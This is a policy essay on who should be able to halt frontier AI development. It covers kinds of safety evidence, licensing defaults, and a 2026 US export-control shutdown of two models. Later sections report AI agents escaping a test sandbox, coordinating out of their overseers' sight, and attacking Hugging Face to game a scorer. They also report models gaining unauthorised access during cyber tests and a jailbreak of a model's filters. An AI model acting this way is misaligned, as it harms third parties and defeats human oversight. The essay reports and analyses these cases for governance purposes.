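# Who should have the power to halt or restrict frontier AI development when safety verification is inadequate

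## What does it mean to halt a frontier AI developer?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Frontier models write software, help with research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and a model might also act against its developer's wishes before anyone notices. Developers therefore carry out safety verification, the tests, audits and arguments meant to show that a model and the way the company stores and uses it are acceptably safe.

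The company that built the model usually also decides whether this evidence is good enough to continue. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), and many allied organisations asked the leaders of the US Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers restraining it at signs of trouble, by choice or under compulsion. By then the US government had used legal compulsion once, when it took two models offline in June 2026.

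Halting a developer can mean suspending or restricting a product launch, a training run or the company's private use of a finished model. A binding instruction to do this, called a stop order, can prevent different harms depending on which of these activities it covers.

### The stages of a model's life

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and tests, describes in unusual detail what happened next.

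Anthropic saved snapshots of Mythos Preview at various points in training, and early signs suggested that the model would be very capable. An authority could in principle have forbidden or interrupted the training run, but it would have had to know that the run was under way and to judge an unfinished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise during training, when they are also hardest to detect.

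Next came internal use, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Anthropic was worried enough about damage to its own systems that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff access to an early version. Access began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published the system card. In a separate risk report on the model, Anthropic describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other autonomous tasks. It acknowledges in the system card that it found some problems in its safety processes only after this use had begun.

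A halt on internal use would bar a developer's staff from using a model, either entirely or for certain work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that internal use deserves separate attention because a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could skew safety studies, plant weaknesses in code or poison the data used to train its successor. Some models may also never be released, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, so a rule about public release would not cover them.

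In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software, for cyber defence only. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company decided against general release. Anthropic's safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds) did not require that decision. An outside authority could also have restricted the limited release, by capping the number of partners or narrowing what they were allowed to do with the model.

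Mythos Preview never reached the last stage, so its successor serves as the example here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one new set of weights, which Anthropic released in two forms on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but filters redirected requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 ran without the relevant filters and was available only to vetted partners. A stop order at this stage can therefore apply to one form of a model and not the other. It also disrupts customers, because their work now depends on the product.

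### From extra conditions to withdrawal

The mildest intervention is to allow the release with conditions, and an authority might require filters like Fable 5's. If the release is delayed, the developer loses time. Restricting access, as with Mythos Preview, keeps the model in use but leaves fewer people able to misuse it.

All three leave the company free to use the model internally. A developer that may not sell a model can still use it to build the next one, so a ban on release alone does not address the risk of runaway progress in AI research, which is some people's main fear.

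Suspending internal use closes some or all of that gap. Anthropic has begun a small experiment with this. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a much longer wait, perhaps nine months after a model finishes training, before companies could use it for AI research.

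Stopping training goes further, because it holds back models that do not yet exist. Two developers held back their own training in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a security incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The AI company Hugging Face had been breached in an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic, which was not responding to an incident, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and to improve alignment. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on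 post-training anyway, and nobody in the thread could point to a way to check.

For a pause across the whole industry, the AI Futures Project proposes a rule that inspectors could check more easily. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models and leave any excess idle, so none would be available for frontier training. The group concedes that companies might generate training data in advance and that engineers would keep making existing models cheaper to run. Its looser version reserves 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish.

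Withdrawing a released model is one of the more severe restrictions because it takes away something people already rely on. It also works only while the developer still controls the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, so an order to Meta could not have recovered them.

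### Evaluation, audit and safety case

Any decision to stop or to go on rests on evidence of roughly three sorts.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic, for instance, tested whether Mythos 5 could develop working attacks on software, and found it far ahead of the earlier Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. This result is evidence of the model's skill, but it doesn't show whether the company's filters will work or whether a thief could copy the weights.

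An audit covers the company as well as the model. Outsiders compare what a developer does with a standard or with the developer's own claims. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues report. That exercise covered only a subset of systems, but broader ones may follow, because the White House has announced that six companies will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The background is an accord of 29 September that six developers signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) stresses that its commitments are voluntary.

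A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview has this structure. It considers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research. It then describes how Anthropic uses the model, what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and argues from this that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". A reader can accept every test result in such a document and still disagree that the results support the conclusion.

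The AI Futures Project would have outside assessors quantify that step, and would let the government require, for example, less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors. It is a separate and harder question when any of these kinds of evidence becomes too weak to rely on.

### Two defaults

Suppose the evidence is inconclusive. What happens next depends on where the law starts from.

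Under one default, a developer may continue until someone orders it to stop. An authority sets standards, monitors for breaches and penalizes them, and in serious cases it can bar a company from the market. Anderljung and colleagues note that this kind of enforcement happens after a breach has occurred. The developer can continue while the authority finds the problem, builds its case and acts.

Under the other default, the developer may not proceed until someone approves. This is pre-release approval, or licensing, and most countries use it for new medicines, whose makers have to show that they are safe enough to sell. The developer must therefore wait while safety is in doubt, or while a slow or overworked regulator reaches a decision. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was appropriate only for the highest-risk activities and excessive for the models of that time.

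They also asked whether the licence should cover only a model's release, much like the rules for medicines, and gave three reasons for considering a licence for development as well. Thieves can steal a model before release, companies use models internally long before releasing them, and a developer may never intend to release a model widely.

Bills now before the US Congress mix two defaults, one requiring developers to get approval before proceeding and the other letting them proceed until the government stops them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, with approval required before release, and says it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal or external use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block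 a release that looks unacceptably dangerous. It would also let the Secretary issue emergency halting orders, which follow the second default.

The choice of default matters most where safety verification is poor. If tests could settle whether a model is safe, both systems would reach the same decision and differ only in speed. When tests cannot settle it, the public bears the consequences of the uncertainty if development is allowed by default, and the developer and its would-be customers bear them if it is not.

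### Who might decide

Seven candidates come up repeatedly. They differ in what they can see and in what they want.

| Who decides | What it knows | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The most: training records, internal tests, incidents | Revenue and a lead if it goes on; trust if it stops in time |
| Its competitors | The technology, but little of a rival's private evidence | Time to catch up while a rival stands still |
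| Private verifiers | What developers show them, plus experience across companies | Fees, often from the companies they judge |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand, if its staff can interpret it | Credit for safety, and protection from blame |
| A court | What the parties put before it, usually late | Little directly, beyond its reputation for fairness |
| The head of government | Intelligence and advisers' briefings | Political credit, and leverage over companies |
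| An international body | What its member states pass on | A larger role, within limits its members set |

The main difficulty lies with the developer, which is the best-informed party but also has the most to lose from a halt. Karpf (2026) raises this objection to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf writes, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed how the industry should slow down. A regulator would have a weaker conflict of interest but would not know as much. Although Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating the large developers as companies, they say the government is short of technical expertise in this area.

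### Four powers

Much of the argument over "who should be able to stop AI" runs together four powers that different bodies could hold.

The first power a regulator would use is the power to demand evidence, which might mean requiring documents, inspecting a site or commissioning an audit. Without a legal right to do so, an outsider sees only what the company chooses to show, and ARI complains that the voluntary commitments apply only as far as the companies allow. A legal right can also be limited. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify what information about that use developers should disclose.

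Judging the evidence takes different skills from collecting it, and different people can do the two jobs. The MONITOR Act and a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give much of the judging to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to judge developers' safety practices. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, covers both collecting and judging evidence. That access does not by itself give an evaluator the authority to stop anything.

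Ordering a stop is the coercive power, and the one most people have in mind. It requires legal authority and someone accountable for the consequences, which is a reason to give it to a public official even where private experts make the safety judgment. An official who can order a stop but cannot demand evidence has to rely on rumour or on what the company volunteers.

A court or another body that did not issue the order has the power to review it. The reviewer asks whether the official had the authority to issue the order, whether the evidence supported it and whether a milder measure would have been enough. The reviewer can also hold the official to restart conditions, which are what the developer must show before it may resume. Someone can also challenge a regulator's decision to let a developer continue.

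In the 24 hours before its staff got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic alone gathered the evidence, judged it and had the power to refuse access.

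## What happened when the US government took two models offline in June 2026?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from general release, the US government had no settled way of dealing with such a model. The Commerce Department had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their new models, but, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these did not cover every frontier developer.

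Officials worked on an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, for part of the spring. They abandoned a May draft with a longer review window, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

### The order of 2 June

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a review of the most capable models. They had to develop a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company that joined could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners",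 and officials would help choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and Trump set no limit on how long that release could last before the public got the model. The benchmark also deals only with cyber abilities, so a model would not count as covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

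Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. According to an article in the law and policy journal Just Security, Trump could hardly have gone further, because a president needs either an existing statute or a new one from Congress to make developers ask for permission, and Trump invoked neither. But section 3(c) restricts only what officials may do under section 3. They kept whatever powers they had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

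### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

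On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials, according to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026). Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and obtain information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

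An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not mention any such request in its statement that Friday night.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign national, in any country, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

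Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could have done little to meet that condition, which depended on work inside the government.

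### How an export rule reached every user

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. New controls normally go through a public rule-making process in which companies can comment on a draft.

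An "is-informed" letter is much faster. BIS uses it to inform a single company that certain exports now need a licence, and the requirement applies at once. The government does not publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China.

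Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. FindLaw's version of the section lets the Secretary impose interim controls on such technologies by informing a person that a licence is required, although the process for identifying those technologies includes a notice and comment period. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

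Lutnick also relied on a regulation on foreign military intelligence. It allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence use in listed countries, including China and Russia. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial. So although Lutnick's letter only told Anthropic to apply for a licence, it came close to a ban and worked as a stop order.

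Export rules can apply within the United States through "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco use Fable 5 would count as an export to Canada.

Shutting off everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that evening, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time and Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough, because many businesses connect their own software to the model. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that internal tools, automated agents and code-management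 systems can all pass on requests from foreign staff. Anthropic would also have needed every American customer to sort its own employees by nationality.

Under the reported terms, Anthropic's American staff could still use both models and train their successors. The letter almost completely stopped public release but only partly restricted internal use. Rozenshtein points out that the excluded staff may have included some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

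### What was new

The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Weights are fairly natural to control, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights and only send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back.

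It is doubtful whether remote use of a model counts as an export. In three advisory opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside the rules as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions since, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the Commerce Department does not yet have this power.

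Rozenshtein suggests the government could reply that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and that an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might fit that definition. But most of what Fable 5 produces is unrelated to cyberattacks, so to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

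Lutnick also applied his order to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies, although the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries. Mayer Brown calls this geographical reach unprecedented, but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give some factual basis for the fear of military-intelligence use.

Legion, a litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, raised some of these objections in a lawsuit it filed against the government on 23 June, as The Star reported in *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the statute. He withdrew the controls a week later, after talks with Anthropic.

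### How serious was the jailbreak?

Rozenshtein reports the government's view, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the technique essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the government had so far given its evidence only verbally, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks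 a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic added that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company had not mentioned on 12 June. But Anthropic then gave the same task to at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

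If those results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not stop attackers from getting anything in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had got past the filters only within this margin. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

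Most of this evidence comes from the company whose product was at stake, and it concerns one technique. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show what a determined attacker could have obtained from Fable 5 by building on that technique. Amazon found a gap within days of a launch that followed thousands of hours of testing, so an official could reasonably have wondered what else the testers had missed.

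### Was the government right to act?

The best argument for the order starts with Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same weights behind filters, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who hears from a credible source that the filters are starting to fail may not have time for a full evaluation, and a suspension can be reversed, while a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid often can't. If the official account is accurate, the government also tried a voluntary pause first.

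William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, partly supports this caution in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He considers uncontrolled access to such technology clearly dangerous and says technology companies are wrong to believe they can always fix a problem permanently. But he is not enthusiastic about strict controls, because they push buyers towards foreign alternatives. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) strongly criticizes the administration's AI policy but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

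Officials also objected that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An export control suits that concern much better than it suits the jailbreak. The concern could have justified removing one partner, but hardly shutting down a different product worldwide.

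More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on Sunday 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions, Reuters reported. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later put the number of signatories above 120. Network defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do, so the shutdown took a tool away from them as well.

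Four members of the House, two from each party, were more concerned with how Lutnick had reached his decision. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked him about points his order had left unclear. They wanted to know which technical evaluations he had relied on, whether officials had tested rival models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would have to happen before he lifted the controls and who would decide.

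Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block an unsafe model. Its chief executive had called for such a power days earlier, and the company repeated the point on the night of the shutdown. But it said the government should use a process set out in law, with clear standards and technical evidence. Without such a process, outsiders could not easily rule out retaliation by an administration that was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. In August, a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of the company, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

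A pause of a few days while experts checked Amazon's report looks defensible, given what officials had heard by that Friday. It is much harder to defend an order with no written account of the danger, no end date and no stated conditions for restarting, particularly once tests suggested that other models on the market could do the same things.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He allowed more than 100 listed US companies and agencies to use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, though only for organisations the government had approved. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so its safety depended entirely on its filters.

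Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. That is awkward if Anthropic is right that the original behaviour was routine defensive work.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he said he lifted them because Anthropic had committed to looking for and addressing security risks, cooperating with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

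Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. Before broadly releasing any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help with the tests. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government testing and research, and work on a voluntary industry-wide standard. These promises mostly concern later models. In the terms made public, neither Anthropic nor Lutnick named a test result that Fable 5 had to achieve before it could return.

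To make the next dispute less arbitrary, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Scores would depend on how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak Amazon found would score low for the gain over existing tools, because weaker models could do the same. Officials might have scored it differently, but they would have had to say which criteria they disagreed on.

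### The request to OpenAI

Before its dispute with Anthropic was over, the administration intervened with a second developer, OpenAI, this time without a licence requirement. The White House's cybersecurity and science and technology policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

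OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In public, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

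The company said it did not want this to become normal. In a blog post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including network defenders. It agreed to the request as a short-term step that it hoped would lead to a wider release within weeks.

The administration approved OpenAI's broad release on 8 July. The release followed the next day, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the restriction had lasted 13 days.

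The Center for American Progress thinks calling this voluntary is misleading. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when, according to officials, it turned down a request to pause. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, including concern about misuse. But the administration had shown it was willing to use legal force, and any developer receiving such a request would have taken that into account.

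### The unpublished framework

The agencies' deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. By then the big companies had read the rules, but developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that hasn't seen the rules can hardly prepare for them and would struggle to show that officials had applied them unfairly.

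Duball took the separate accord of 29 September to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The August framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments.

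Critics on both the left and the right call the result de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order of 2 June as involuntary pre-approval from the start, and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

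The description fits OpenAI's case well, since the company held back a finished model until the government approved it. It fits Anthropic's less well. If Reuters's source is right, Anthropic already had government approval for Fable 5 and lost the use of the model after three days. A company with a formal licence would normally know what it had to do to keep it and could appeal if an official revoked it. Trump's executive order says it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so it gives developers that submit models for review no such protection.

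## When is safety verification too weak to go on?

When Lutnick took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, he had heard that Fable 5's safeguards had failed. Evidence of danger is the most familiar reason to intervene, but an authority might also step in because nobody has good evidence that a model is safe, or because the developer has not done what it promised in its own safety framework. Each ground requires a different kind of proof, and a law that allows intervention only on evidence of danger will exclude many cases in which outsiders have good cause to worry.

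### Three grounds for stopping

Evidence of danger comes from a test or an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, unexpectedly found some in July 2026. In an exercise, it asked Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber filters off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Experts can disagree about why, but they have a record of the behaviour to examine.

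A lack of evidence of safety is harder to identify. A developer may have had only a few days for testing, used tests that the model could recognise, or never checked whether its monitoring works. In these cases, nobody has found a problem, but the checks were too weak to be reassuring.

AISI applied something like this standard to itself after the July incident. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations because its security needed work, without having to show that the next test would end in disaster. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause lasted until AISI had tightened internet access, set up real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

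A developer breaches its safety framework if, for example, it promised to run a test before internal use and then skipped it. A breach is usually the easiest ground to establish, because an official only has to compare what the developer promised with what it did. But a breach can be trivial, and a developer that keeps every promise may have promised too little. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's framework since the previous report.

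### What a test of "imminent" catastrophe misses

If a law let officials halt a developer only when a catastrophe was imminent, they would have to identify a particular harm, explain how the model would cause it and show that it was about to happen. Evidence of danger can sometimes meet that standard, as it would if thieves had copied a model's weights and were using the model to attack a power grid.

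Missing evidence of safety almost never shows that harm is imminent. An untested model may be harmless, and even if it isn't, nobody can say what it will do or when. Some harms would also build up too slowly to count as imminent, such as faults that a model doing AI research passes on to its successor. A developer that skips a required test has clearly breached its safety framework, but the breach doesn't show that a disaster is near either.

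The standard also gives developers a reason to test less. Officials need findings to meet it, and many of these come from developers' own tests, so less testing leaves officials with less to act on.

Requiring imminence is still useful for some purposes. No developer has run every possible test, so an official who may act on any gap in the evidence can always find one. An imminence requirement guards against that, and it suits emergency orders, which take effect before the company has had a chance to respond. But as the only ground for stopping, it applies very late. In July, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors were reacting to an attack by OpenAI's models on another company. The attack was over before OpenAI knew about it.

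### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. Each agent, a copy of a model working through a task by itself, was supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. Many agents got out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and datasets. An internal research prototype led the effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part. Neither had the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, because this was an internal evaluation.

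OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

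The agents that started this had mostly received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and looked for a way to pass anyway. Within hours they could produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

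Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, sets out what OpenAI knew and when. The activity leading up to the breach began in May. The main attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

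During the attack, OpenAI had no evidence of danger, so an official who could act only on such evidence would have had no grounds to act. Even full knowledge of the attack might not have been enough, because the agents were trying to get a better test score, and a break-in at an AI company, with no deaths or injuries, is far from what most people would call a catastrophe.

Someone could have noticed much earlier that evidence of safety was missing. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents without its usual safeguards, and it had no monitoring that could reliably alert staff when agents left the test environment. An inspector who asked for proof that the isolation and monitoring worked might have uncovered this before July, though that is far from certain, since OpenAI's own staff had missed it.

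Release rules would not have helped much, because the prototype that led the attack was used only inside OpenAI. The Trump administration approved the broad release of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, the day the attack began.

Evidence of a serious incident sat in Anthropic's files for more than six months before anyone there noticed it. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. In August, while gathering material for METR, its staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After these incidents, Axios' *AI's agent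 containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments.

### How good is the evidence now?

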